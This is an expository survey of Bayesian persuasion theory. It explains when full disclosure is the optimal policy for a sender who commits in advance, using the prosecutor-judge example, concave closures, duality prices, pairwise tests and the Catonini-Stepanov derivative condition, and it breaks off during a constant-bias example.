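# When full disclosure is optimal for a privately informed sender who can commit to any disclosure policy

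## What does a sender choose when she commits to a disclosure policy?

Bayesian persuasion is a model in which a sender influences a receiver's decision by choosing what information he will get. She can change what he believes, but she cannot pay him or change what he wants. He knows that she chose the information with her own interests in mind, and he revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. *Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) and *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) pioneered this literature. Its distinctive assumption is that the sender can commit, which means that she announces a rule for disclosing information and then has to follow it.

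The simplest disclosure policy is to tell the receiver everything. Catonini and Stepanov (2023), in *On the Optimality of Full Disclosure*, regard this as a realistic goal in many settings where a more complicated scheme might not be, such as organisations with transparency policies. But a sender who can choose any policy may do better with a vague one, depending on how her interests relate to the receiver's.

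### The model

The receiver has to choose an action a. How good each action is depends on the state of the world ω, a fact that he does not know. His utility is U(ω,a) and the sender's is V(ω,a), so the two may want different actions in the same state. They start from a common prior p, which gives each state ω a probability p(ω). Events then run in this order:

1. The sender publicly chooses a disclosure policy, a rule that turns states into messages.
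2. Chance settles the state, and the sender learns it.
3. The policy generates a message, which the receiver sees.
4. The receiver updates his prior to a posterior belief q and takes the action with the highest expected utility under q. If two actions tie, he takes the one that the sender prefers.

The sender knows no more than the receiver does at step 1. She gets her private information at step 2, after she has committed to how it will be disclosed. A school, for example, chooses a coarse grading scheme before its teachers find out which students are able, and the scheme determines how much of what they learn will reach employers through transcripts. Kamenica and Gentzkow give this example and that of an agency choosing how to score hospitals. Because the sender does not know the state when she chooses a policy, the receiver learns nothing about the state from her choice. She also judges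 a policy by its average result over all states, so she may accept one that will hurt her in some of them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow mostly describe a sender who never knows more than the receiver. She designs a test and both of them see the result, as when a soft-drink maker runs a public taste test. The mathematics is the same as for a privately informed sender who commits to a disclosure policy, because a test is also a rule from states to messages. The model also allows for a sender who cannot learn everything. One can define ω as the result of the most informative test she could run, and U(ω,a) is then the receiver's expected utility given that result.

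Law and custom supply several forms of commitment. Major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered its design before enrolling subjects. Firms commit in advance, by contract or reputation, to which information they will collect for performance reviews. In *Brady v. Maryland* the United States Supreme Court held that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will report evidence against the accused anyway, so Kamenica and Gentzkow think it fair to assume that the court hears all the evidence.

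### From policies to beliefs

Formally, a disclosure policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over messages, and π(m|ω) is the probability of message m when the state is ω. Under full disclosure every message reveals the state. At the other extreme, a policy with the same distribution in every state reveals nothing. Between them lie policies with pooling messages, which the sender uses in more than one state. On seeing message m, the receiver computes

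q(ω) = π(m|ω) p(ω) / Pr(m),

where Pr(m) is the total probability of m, the sum of π(m|ω) p(ω) over all states.

The wording of a message has no effect beyond the posterior that it produces. A policy is therefore, for all practical purposes, a lottery over posteriors. Write τ(q) for the probability that the receiver ends up with belief q. Whatever the policy, these posteriors average to the prior:

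Σ τ(q) q(ω) = p(ω) for every state ω,

with the sum running over the posteriors that can occur. To see why, multiply the formula for q(ω) by Pr(m) and add up over messages. The right-hand side becomes p(ω) times the sum of π(m|ω), and that sum is one. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this property Bayes plausibility. It means that no policy can make a rational receiver more confident of guilt on average: if some messages raise his estimate, others must lower it.

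Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. Take any lottery τ whose posteriors average to the prior, create one message for each posterior q, and send that message in state ω with probability

π(m|ω) = q(ω) τ(q) / p(ω).

For each state these probabilities sum to one because the posteriors average to p(ω). The total probability of the message is τ(q), so Bayes' rule gives the posterior q(ω). The sender can therefore choose directly among lotteries over beliefs.

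Let â(q) be the receiver's action at belief q. The value function v(q) is the sender's expected payoff when he holds that belief, that is, the sum of q(ω) V(ω,â(q)) over all states ω. She chooses the τ that maximizes Σ τ(q) v(q), subject to the averaging condition. Full disclosure, one of the policies available to her, makes the receiver certain of each state ω with probability p(ω), so her expected payoff from it is Σ p(ω) V(ω,â(ω)), where â(ω) is the action he takes when he knows the state is ω.

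### The prosecutor and the judge

The best-known example in the field, from Kamenica and Gentzkow, has two states (the defendant is guilty or innocent) and two actions (the judge convicts or acquits). The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets utility 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so he convicts when he believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

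If the judge learns nothing, he always acquits. If the prosecutor discloses everything, the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor's best policy uses two messages, "guilty" and "innocent". She sends "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones get the message "guilty". When the judge sees this message, he puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. The other 40 get the message "innocent", so he knows they are innocent and acquits them.

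| Policy (per 100 defendants) | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best policy | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the policy to maximise convictions, yet he convicts 60% of all defendants. His verdicts are rational given what he is told. But he gains nothing from the information, because his verdicts are right 70% of the time, as they would be if he acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

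No policy can convict more than 60% of defendants. Every conviction requires a posterior probability of guilt of at least 0.5, and the posteriors must average 0.3, so half the conviction rate cannot exceed 0.3. Full disclosure falls short of this bound because it raises the judge's posterior to 1 when the defendant is guilty, although 0.5 is enough to convict. If the prosecutor started from her best policy and split the message "guilty" into two messages that reveal the truth, half of the 60 defendants it covers would go free.

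Full disclosure is therefore not automatically best. Rayo and Segal reach a similar conclusion in a different setting, where a sender proposes prospects that vary in their profit to her and their relevance to the receiver. She typically profits most by pooling profitable prospects of little relevance with relevant ones that earn her less, so that the receiver accepts both.

But this result depends on the prosecutor's preferences. If she had wanted correct verdicts, as the judge does, full disclosure would have given her 100 out of 100 and her actual policy only 70. Whenever U and V coincide, full disclosure is optimal, because a fully informed receiver takes the action that is best for both of them in every state. In most interesting cases, the sender is somewhere between sharing the receiver's aims and caring only about the action.

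### How much commitment does this take?

The prosecutor's policy requires her to send the message "innocent" for 40 of every 100 defendants, although she would rather send "guilty" each time. If the judge thought that she sent "guilty" for these defendants too, that message would no longer persuade him. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, break the commitment assumption into separate parts: the receiver knows how the sender gathers her information, she passes on all of it, and she cannot fabricate or misreport results.

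The sender does not need all of this commitment power. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the receiver knows which test the sender ran, letting her conceal the result, but not falsify it, leaves the equilibrium outcomes unchanged. Their result covers a sender who learns only what the test shows, not one who learns the state itself and so has more to conceal. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the sender privately runs a number of tests that the receiver does not know, and shows him only the results she likes. There is still an equilibrium that gives her the full-commitment payoff, provided that she can always run at least one test and that the receiver has a justifiable response that is bad enough for her, in every state, to deter deviations. Such a response always exists when the sender cares only about the receiver's action.

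Their main result lets the receiver believe anything after a disclosure he did not expect. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, require his beliefs to be consistent with the evidence he sees, and they reach a weaker conclusion. Their sender commits to one public test but may run others in secret. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many she can run, and her best public test leaves beliefs that she could improve by selective disclosure, she gets less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The prosecutor, however, still gets her 60% in some equilibrium. The sender in this model can always get the payoff from full disclosure, because a secret test adds nothing to a public test that reveals the state.

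Full disclosure is harder to sustain when the receiver cannot see how the sender produces her messages. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a receiver who observes only how often each message occurs, as an employer might know a university's grade distribution but not how it grades. Suppose a dealer has 30 good cars and 70 bad ones, and buyers want at least an even chance of a good car. The dealer earns 2 on any car sold, and an unsold car is worth 1 to her if good and 0 if bad. If she could commit to a disclosure policy, she would pass all the good cars and 30 bad ones, for a total of 120. Without commitment, she could secretly pass 60 bad cars and fail all the good ones. Buyers would still see 60 passes and 40 fails, and if they kept buying, her total would rise to 150. Because buyers foresee such swaps, no car sells.

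The prosecutor has no reason to make such a swap, because a conviction is worth the same to her whoever the defendant is. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible in their sense when the sender's payoff does not depend on the state. In a used-goods market with competitive prices, however, they find that a seller with full commitment would reveal quality perfectly, but that a seller cannot credibly reveal anything useful if buyers see only the message frequencies.

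Repeated dealings can replace a binding rule. Best and Quigley (2024), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, consider a long-lived sender whose credibility comes only from a public record of past accuracy, and show that a record of coarse summary statistics can support the commitment outcome without loss. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, allow commitment to be partial. An institution issues the official report with some probability and otherwise releases whatever message the sender likes.

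Laboratory subjects understand commitment, though imperfectly. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) had senders report on a ball drawn from an urn with one red and two blue balls. Receivers earned money for guessing the colour correctly, and senders earned money whenever the receiver guessed red. In one treatment, the sender's announced policy determined the message with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the message came from a policy that she could revise after seeing the ball. The experimenters measured informativeness by the correlation between the true colour and the guess that an ideal Bayesian would make. It averaged 0.43 for the announced policies and 0.02 for the revised ones, so senders used commitment to make themselves believable. When the rules barred lies but permitted silence, the revised policies were more informative, at 0.99 compared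 with 0.83 for the announced ones. Some subjects, whom the experimenters call commitment blind, behaved under commitment as if there were none.

Full commitment is a strong assumption in many settings, and Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, defend it mainly as a useful benchmark. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other communication game gives the sender a larger gain, so her payoff under commitment is an upper bound on what she can achieve by any form of talk or proof.

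### When does nothing beat full disclosure?

For a sender with this much power, full disclosure is optimal if

Σ p(ω) V(ω,â(ω)) ≥ Σ τ(q) v(q)

for every lottery τ whose posteriors average to the prior. For which preferences U and V does this hold? With finitely many states the prior itself drops out of the question, so long as it gives every state some chance. If a pooling message would pay under one such prior, the sender can reproduce the same posterior under any other, perhaps with a smaller probability, and reveal the state the rest of the time. What remains is a question about how the receiver responds to information and what those responses are worth to the sender.

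The answer may differ if the sender cannot commit and, once she knows the state, can withhold proof but cannot lie. It may differ again if she commits after learning something, because her choice of policy can then reveal part of what she knows.

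## Which beliefs must be checked to show that full disclosure is best?

Full disclosure is optimal if it does at least as well as every other lottery over posteriors that averages to the prior. There are infinitely many such lotteries, but it is enough to check one message at a time. Each message leaves the receiver with some belief q, and the sender could have split it into messages that reveal the state. If this split doesn't lower her expected payoff at any q, no policy beats full disclosure.

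### The concave closure

The concave closure v̂ of the value function v is the most that the sender can get by choosing a disclosure policy. For each prior p,

v̂(p) = the highest value of Σ τ(q) v(q) over all lotteries τ whose posteriors average to p.

Kamenica and Gentzkow define v̂ as the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v, which comes to the same thing. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points of its graph never rises above the graph.)

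With two states, this can be shown on a graph. In the prosecutor example, let q be the probability of guilt, so that v is 0 when q is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A policy with two messages corresponds to two points on the graph of v, one on each side of the prior. The prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between them. The best line runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1). Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is her 60% conviction rate. Full disclosure gives the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), whose height at the prior is only 0.3.

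Let v(ω) = V(ω,â(ω)) be the sender's payoff when the receiver is certain of ω. Full disclosure is optimal if and only if its payoff, Σ p(ω) v(ω), equals v̂(p). But v̂ is often hard to compute when there are many states. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, call the method conceptually attractive but not always tractable. One can still check whether full disclosure is optimal without computing v̂.

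### The exact test

Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the prior gives each of them positive probability. Then full disclosure is optimal if and only if

v(q) ≤ Σ q(ω) v(ω) for every belief q.

The left side is the sender's payoff if she leaves the receiver at belief q, and the right side is her expected payoff, at that belief, if she instead reveals the state to him.

To prove that the condition is sufficient, take any lottery τ whose posteriors average to the prior. Applying the inequality to each posterior and then changing the order of summation gives

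Σ τ(q) v(q) ≤ Σ τ(q) Σ q(ω) v(ω) = Σ v(ω) Σ τ(q) q(ω) = Σ p(ω) v(ω).

The last step uses the fact that the posteriors average to p(ω). No lottery does better than full disclosure.

To prove that it is necessary, suppose that the inequality fails at some belief q\*. Choose a positive number ε so small that ε q\*(ω) ≤ p(ω) in every state, which is possible because every p(ω) is positive. In state ω the sender now sends a pooling message with probability ε q\*(ω)/p(ω) and reveals the state otherwise. The pooling message has total probability ε and leaves the receiver with exactly the belief q\*. Her expected payoff is

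ε v(q\*) + Σ [p(ω) − ε q\*(ω)] v(ω) = Σ p(ω) v(ω) + ε [v(q\*) − Σ q\*(ω) v(ω)].

The last bracket is positive by assumption, so full disclosure is not optimal. The proof also shows that full disclosure is the only optimal policy, apart from differences in how messages are worded, if the inequality is strict at every belief that leaves the receiver unsure. Any policy that sometimes induces such a belief then gives the sender a lower expected payoff than full disclosure.

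The prior does not appear in the test. It affects only how much the sender can gain when the test fails, because it limits how large ε can be. The prosecutor's test fails at q = 0.5, where v is 1 but full disclosure yields only 0.5. With a prior of 0.3, pooling at this belief gains her 30 convictions per hundred defendants. If only 1% of defendants were guilty, she could send the pooling message only 2% of the time. Full disclosure would still be suboptimal, because she would convict two defendants in a hundred instead of one.

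Whether saying nothing is optimal, by contrast, depends on the prior. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that, with finitely many states, saying nothing is optimal if and only if some linear function of beliefs equals v at the prior and is nowhere below v. The prosecutor does best by saying nothing if the prior probability of guilt is 0 or at least 0.5, but not if it is between 0 and 0.5.

### Convexity is more than the test requires

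Convexity of v is a familiar sufficient condition. It means that v at an average of two beliefs is never more than the average of v at those beliefs. Any belief q is an average of certainties, with weights q(ω), so a convex v passes the test. But convexity restricts every possible split of a belief, including those that leave the receiver unsure, while the test concerns only splits that fully reveal the truth.

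The difference matters when a little information would hurt the sender and the whole truth would help her. Suppose that a project either succeeds or fails, and let q be the probability of success. An investor puts in nothing if q is below 1/2, half of the available money if q is at least 1/2 but short of certainty, and all of it if he is certain of success. The sender's payoff is the fraction he invests, so

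- v(q) = 0 for q below 1/2,
- v(q) = 1/2 for q from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1,
- v(1) = 1.

Full disclosure gives her an expected payoff of q at belief q, because the investor puts in everything with probability q and nothing otherwise. Her payoff without disclosure is 0 when q is below 1/2, and 1/2 when q is from 1/2 up to certainty. Neither exceeds q, so the test holds at every belief and full disclosure is optimal for every prior.

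Yet v is not convex. If a message moves an investor's belief from 0.6 to either 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, the sender's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because she loses the whole investment after bad news and gets no more money after good news. Revealing the state instead would raise her expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. Someone who checked convexity might therefore wrongly conclude that full disclosure is not optimal. At q = 1/2 the two sides of the test are equal, so a sender with that prior gets 1/2 from either silence or full disclosure.

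### When only the expected state matters

Much of the literature studies the case in which the states are numbers and v depends on the receiver's belief only through its mean m = Σ q(ω) ω, so that v(q) = g(m). If the receiver wants his action to match the state, with U(ω,a) = −(a − ω)², he chooses a = m, so v has this form if the sender's payoff depends only on the action. It can also have this form when the receiver has only two actions. In *Optimal information disclosure: A linear programming approach*, Kolotilin (2018) considers an employer who hires a student if the student's expected ability exceeds a hiring cost that only the employer knows. If the school gets 1 for each student hired and the cost is independent of ability, g(m) is the probability that the cost is no more than m.

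When the only states are 0 and 1, the mean is the probability of state 1. The functions g = m² and g = √m both equal 0 at m = 0 and 1 at m = 1, so full disclosure is worth m under either.

| Mean m | Value of full disclosure | Value of pooling if g = m² | Value of pooling if g = √m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The first function passes the test at every belief, while the second, g = √m, fails it at every belief short of certainty. Because √m is concave, any information lowers the sender's expected payoff, so she does best to disclose nothing.

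With two states, g only has to stay on or below the straight line between its two endpoints, as the sender's payoff from the investor does; it need not be convex. With more states, the test is harder to pass. Suppose g is still that payoff, equal to 0 when the mean is below 1/2, 1/2 when it is at least 1/2 but below 1, and 1 when it is 1, but the possible states are now 0, 3/4 and 1. If the sender pools states 0 and 3/4 so that their probabilities within the pool are 1/3 and 2/3, the mean is 1/2 and she gets 1/2. If she reveals them instead, she gets 0 with probability 1/3 and 1/2 with probability 2/3, an average of only 1/3, so full disclosure is no longer optimal.

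When the states fill an interval, the sender can choose any two points x and y in it and pool them with any weights α and 1 − α. The test at that belief is

g(αx + (1 − α)y) ≤ α g(x) + (1 − α) g(y),

which is the definition of convexity. A convex g in turn passes the test at beliefs over any number of states. Kolotilin proves that, for a smooth g and a prior with positive density throughout the interval, full disclosure is optimal if and only if g is convex.

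This result also follows from the limits on which distributions of posterior means a policy can produce. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) characterizes these distributions. Kolotilin states the characterization in terms of spreads, so that a distribution of means is feasible if and only if the prior is a mean-preserving spread of it. This means one can recover the prior by adding noise that averages zero to each mean. Under full disclosure no noise is needed, so the means are as dispersed as the prior allows. A sender with a convex g prefers more dispersed means, so full disclosure is optimal for her.

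### How prices certify that a policy is optimal

The sufficiency proof above is an instance of a more general method called duality. To show that a policy is optimal, one finds an upper bound on what any policy could yield and shows that the policy reaches it.

Attach a number λ(ω) to each state so that

v(q) ≤ Σ q(ω) λ(ω) for every belief q.

Averaging this inequality over any feasible lottery gives Σ τ(q) v(q) ≤ Σ p(ω) λ(ω), so the right-hand side is an upper bound on the sender's payoff. Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret λ(ω) as a price. The states are raw materials, and the prior is a producer's stock of them. A message that induces belief q uses materials in the proportions q and earns v(q). A wholesaler who wants to buy the whole stock must offer prices at which no message earns more than its materials would sell for, and he chooses the prices that minimize his total payment. His problem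 is the dual of the sender's. A policy and a set of such prices are both optimal if every message the policy uses earns exactly what its materials would sell for.

In the prosecutor example, we can assign a weight of 2 to a guilty defendant and 0 to an innocent one. The expected weight at belief q is then 2q, which is never less than v(q). Her message "guilty" induces q = 0.5, where v(q) and 2q are both 1, and her message "innocent" induces q = 0, where both are 0. Since the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, the upper bound on her payoff is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which confirms that she cannot convict more than 60% of defendants.

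Under full disclosure, each message reveals the state with certainty, so λ(ω) must equal v(ω) for every state ω. Substituting these values into the inequality for λ gives the exact test of whether full disclosure is optimal.

With infinitely many states, the test is still sufficient because the first half of the proof still holds. The second half can fail. If the prior spreads probability smoothly over an interval, each state has probability zero, and there may be no positive ε with which to build the pooling message. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1. The sender gets 1 if the receiver assigns probability 1/2 to each of the states 0.2 and 0.8, and 0 at any other belief. The test fails at that belief, but no policy can induce it with positive probability, so full disclosure is optimal, as is every other policy. Price functions with tall, narrow peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 bring the ceiling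 arbitrarily close to zero, but no continuous price function makes it exactly zero.

Dworczak and Kolotilin show that optimal prices exist if v is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a fixed limit on how fast it can change as the belief changes. If the prior also has full support (it puts positive probability on every region of the state space), the belief test is again necessary and sufficient. With finitely many states and a positive prior on each, optimal prices exist even if v is not Lipschitz continuous.

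### When two states at a time are enough

Checking every belief can still be a lot of work. With three states the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and each further state adds a dimension. Kolotilin proves that under certain assumptions one can ignore any belief that involves more than two states. Full disclosure is then optimal if and only if, for all states ω₁ and ω₂ and every probability ρ between 0 and 1,

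ρ V(ω₁,a) + (1 − ρ) V(ω₂,a) ≤ ρ V(ω₁,â(ω₁)) + (1 − ρ) V(ω₂,â(ω₂)),

where a is the action that the receiver takes when he gives ω₁ probability ρ and ω₂ the rest.

Catonini and Stepanov set out the assumptions behind this result:

1. The states and the actions each lie in a closed, bounded interval.
2. The marginal utilities U_a and V_a are continuous in the state and continuously differentiable in the action.
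3. At every belief, the receiver's expected utility has a single peak in his action, and the peak lies inside the interval.
4. His best action is monotone in the state, so it always moves in the same direction as the state rises.

Kolotilin calls the combination of the last two "single crossing". His original model has a receiver with private information and a yes-or-no choice, but he shows that it is equivalent to one in which an uninformed receiver picks a number. The number corresponds to the cutoff at which the informed receiver switches from no to yes.

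It helps to look at how the receiver's action responds to a message that pools many states. At his chosen action a, his expected marginal utility is zero:

Σ q(ω) U_a(ω,a) = 0.

In some of the pooled states the receiver would prefer an action higher than a (U_a is positive), and in others a lower one (U_a is negative), but U_a averages to zero across the pool. If we pool just one state of each kind, in proportions that make U_a average to zero, the receiver still takes action a. U_a also still averages to zero over the remaining states, so we can repeat the step until every state is in a pair or, if its U_a is zero, on its own.

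Suppose, for example, that the receiver's action equals the expected state, and that a message pools the states 0, 1 and 5 with equal probability. The receiver then chooses 2. The sender can replace this message with two others, one that pools 0 and 5 with probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, and one that pools 1 and 5 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. The receiver still chooses 2 after either message, so nobody's payoff changes. If revealing the truth is at least as good as each two-state message, it is also at least as good as the original message.

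Kolotilin's proof goes through duality. His dual problem has a price λ(ω) for each state, as before, and also a number κ(a) for each action, which measures what the sender would gain from a little slack in the receiver's first-order condition. These have to satisfy

λ(ω) ≥ V(ω,a) + κ(a) U_a(ω,a) for every state and action.

Under any policy U_a averages to zero over the cases in which the receiver takes action a, so the κ terms drop out and the average price is again a ceiling. Full disclosure fixes λ(ω) at V(ω,â(ω)). What remains is to find a suitable κ(a) for each action. Every state that pulls the receiver up from a puts an upper limit on κ(a), and every state that pulls him down puts a lower limit on it. A suitable number exists if no lower limit exceeds an upper one, and to check this one compares the limits two at a time. For a state ω₁ that pulls down and a state ω₂ that pulls up,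 the comparison is

[V(ω₁,a) − V(ω₁,â(ω₁))] / [−U_a(ω₁,a)] ≤ [V(ω₂,â(ω₂)) − V(ω₂,a)] / U_a(ω₂,a).

This is the pairwise test with ρ eliminated. The left side is the sender's loss from revealing ω₁, and the right side is her gain from revealing ω₂, each divided by the strength of the receiver's pull in that state. These ratios are also the starting point for conditions on U and V themselves.

In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025) report that the 2018 duality proof was incomplete at the step claiming that the multipliers κ(a) can be bounded. They prove duality under slightly different assumptions and rederive the pairwise test for a sender who always prefers higher actions and a receiver who prefers higher actions in higher states. They add that full disclosure is the only optimal policy if the inequality is strict for every pair and every ρ.

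Full disclosure is analogous to segregation in matching markets, where a planner who forms teams of two should pair like with like if two mixed teams never produce more than one team of each pure type together. The planner has to consider only equal shares, but a sender can pool two states in any proportion, so every proportion must be checked. As Kolotilin and colleagues remark, this makes full disclosure harder to justify than segregation. Suppose that a judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.8. Full disclosure is then not optimal for the prosecutor, because a message that leaves the probability of guilt at 0.8 always produces a conviction, while revealing the truth about the same defendants convicts only 80% of them. Checking only an even mixture of guilty and innocent defendants would miss this, because the judge never convicts when the probability of guilt is 0.5.

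### Where pairs are not enough

The single peak in the receiver's expected utility is the part of single crossing that matters most for the pairwise test. The argument about cancelling pulls needs an action that is optimal exactly when the expected marginal utility is zero, and a single interior peak guarantees this. Kolotilin and colleagues prove in general that if utilities are smooth and the receiver's expected utility has a single interior peak at every belief, any policy can be replaced by one that pools at most two states in each message and leads to the same actions in the same states. Catonini and Stepanov do not take it for granted that two-state messages suffice, because they do not assume that the receiver's best action is monotone in the state. The argument about cancelling pulls does not use monotonicity, however.

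Their example of what can happen without it involves three castles, one of which is undefended. The sender knows which one, while the receiver thinks each is equally likely to be undefended. The receiver can attack any two. If he attacks the undefended castle, he gets 1 and the sender gets −1. Otherwise, the payoffs are reversed.

If a message narrows the possibilities to two castles, the receiver attacks both and is sure to win, just as he is when he knows the state. The sender gets −1 either way, so every pairwise check holds with equality. But if she says nothing, he has to leave out one castle and wins only two times in three, so her expected payoff is −1/3. The exact test detects this because, at the belief that gives each castle a probability of 1/3, it compares the −1/3 she gets from saying nothing with the −1 she gets from full disclosure.

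More generally, the receiver leaves out the castle he thinks least likely to be undefended. If that probability is z, the sender's payoff is −1 + 2z, which is more than −1 whenever each of the three castles might still be undefended. The payoff is a concave function of the receiver's beliefs, so silence is her best policy under any prior. The pairing argument fails because the receiver's plans of attack can't be ordered so that one state moves him to a higher plan and another to a lower one. If the sender replaces the three-castle message with two-castle messages, he learns from each which castle he can safely ignore, and he changes his plan.

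Kolotilin and colleagues find the same problem in a model of price discrimination, where the receiver is a monopolist who learns something about his customers and then sets a price. His profit can peak at several prices, and a sender who pools only two customer types at a time may do worse than one who pools more. If demand were smooth and the monopolist's profit concave in his price, messages that pool at most two types would again be enough.

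## What must the two parties' preferences be like?

The pairwise test still requires working out the receiver's action at every mixture of each pair of states. Catonini and Stepanov give a condition that avoids this step because it involves only the derivatives of U and V.

### The condition

The theorem concerns a receiver who chooses a number. Its assumptions are:

1. States and actions each lie in a closed, bounded interval. The prior may put all its weight on a few states.
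2. U is twice differentiable and strictly concave in the action, so the receiver's marginal utility U_a falls as the action rises.
3. In every state ω, some available action â(ω) makes U_a zero.
4. V is differentiable in the action.
5. U_a and V_a are continuous in the state.

Strict concavity gives the receiver exactly one best action at each belief, the one at which his expected marginal utility is zero. The theorem puts no restriction on how the state affects either party. The receiver's best action may rise with the state, fall with it, or rise over some ranges and fall over others, and the sender's payoff need not depend on the posterior mean alone.

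Define the ratio

r(ω,a) = V_a(ω,a) / [−U_aa(ω,a)].

The denominator is the speed at which the receiver's marginal utility falls as the action rises. The ratio therefore measures how much the sender gains when the action rises just far enough to lower U_a by one unit. Catonini and Stepanov prove that full disclosure is optimal, whatever the prior, if

r(ω₁,a₁) ≤ r(ω₂,a₂) whenever a₁ < a₂ and U_a(ω₁,a₁) < 0 < U_a(ω₂,a₂).

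The action is too high for the receiver at (ω₁,a₁) and too low at (ω₂,a₂). The sender must value an increase at least as much in the second case, where the receiver wants one, as in the first, where he does not. Catonini and Stepanov describe this as a minimal alignment of interests. It is minimal because the sender may want a higher action in both cases, or a lower one in both, as long as this ranking holds. If V = U, the ratio is negative at the first point and positive at the second, so the condition holds. If V = −U, the signs are reversed and it fails.

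The division by −U_aa accounts for how far the receiver moves. When he learns the state, he adjusts his action until U_a is back to zero, and the more slowly U_a changes with his action, the further he has to move. Suppose that U = −I(ω)(a − ω)²/2, where I(ω) is the weight the receiver puts on errors in state ω, and that the sender wants a high action, so V = a. (Kolotilin and colleagues discuss these receiver preferences as a special case.) The sender's marginal utility is 1 everywhere, but r = 1/I(ω) depends on the state.

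Let the states 0 and 1 be equally likely. If the receiver's loss from an error is three times as large in state 1, he chooses 3/4 when uninformed, and full disclosure lowers the average action to 1/2. If the loss is three times as large in state 0, he chooses 1/4 when uninformed, and full disclosure raises the average action to 1/2. The condition fails in the first case and holds in the second.

### Why it pays to reveal two pooled states

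Take a message that gives ω₁ probability ρ and ω₂ probability 1 − ρ, and let the receiver's best action be higher in ω₂. After this message he chooses some action a₀ between â(ω₁) and â(ω₂), determined by his first-order condition

ρ U_a(ω₁,a₀) + (1 − ρ) U_a(ω₂,a₀) = 0.

The first term is negative and the second positive, and they have the same size. Call it K.

If the sender reveals the state instead, the action falls from a₀ to â(ω₁) in state ω₁ and rises from a₀ to â(ω₂) in state ω₂. Weighted by probability, the changes in her payoff are

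Loss from revealing ω₁ = ρ ∫ V_a(ω₁,a) da, from â(ω₁) to a₀,

Gain from revealing ω₂ = (1 − ρ) ∫ V_a(ω₂,a) da, from a₀ to â(ω₂).

The gain and the loss may each be negative, since the sender need not prefer higher actions. She benefits from the split if the gain is at least as large as the loss. The two integrals generally run over intervals of different lengths, so they can't simply be compared point by point.

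Catonini and Stepanov get round this by a change of variable. Instead of measuring progress along each path by the action, they measure it by the receiver's marginal utility, weighted by probability. With signs chosen to keep it positive, the new variable is

x = −ρ U_a(ω₁,a) on the way down to â(ω₁),

x = (1 − ρ) U_a(ω₂,a) on the way up to â(ω₂).

On both paths, x starts at K because of the first-order condition and ends at 0 because the receiver stops where his marginal utility is zero. Since U_a is strictly decreasing in the action, each value of x corresponds to exactly one action on each path. We call these actions a₁(x) and a₂(x).

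On the first path, a small step of length da changes x by ρ(−U_aa) da, so ρ da equals dx/(−U_aa). The same holds on the second path with 1 − ρ in place of ρ. When we substitute these expressions into the integrals, the probabilities disappear from the integrands:

Gain − Loss = ∫ [r(ω₂,a₂(x)) − r(ω₁,a₁(x))] dx, from 0 to K.

At every x strictly between 0 and K, a₁(x) is below a₀ and a₂(x) is above it. The receiver's marginal utility is negative at the first point and positive at the second, so the condition applies. The bracket is therefore never negative, which means the gain is at least as large as the loss. If the inequality in the condition is strict, the sender strictly gains.

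This formula also connects the condition with the pairwise test. Dividing the loss and the gain by K gives the two ratios that the test compares, each of which is the average of r along one of the paths. The pairwise test requires only the average on the way up to be at least as high as the average on the way down, while Catonini and Stepanov require every value on the way up to be at least as high as every value on the way down. Their condition is easier to check because it does not involve a₀, but it is more restrictive.

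### Two senders who want a higher action

Suppose that U = −(a − ω)²/2 and V = −(a − ω − b)². The receiver wants his action to match the state, while the sender would like it to exceed the state by b. Catonini and Stepanov take this constant bias from the model of strategic communication that Crawford and Sobel published in 1982. Here U_a = ω − a and U_aa = −1, so

r(ω,a) = V_a(ω,a) = 2(ω − a) + 2b.

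The ratio is below 2b where the receiver wants a lower action and above 2b where he wants a higher one. The condition holds for every b.

To see what this means in numbers, let b = 2 and let the states 0 and 1 be equally likely.

| Policy | Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Sender's payoff in state 0 | Sender's payoff in state 1 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0 | 1 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
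| Silence | 1/2 | 1/2 | −2.25 | −6.25 | −4.25 |

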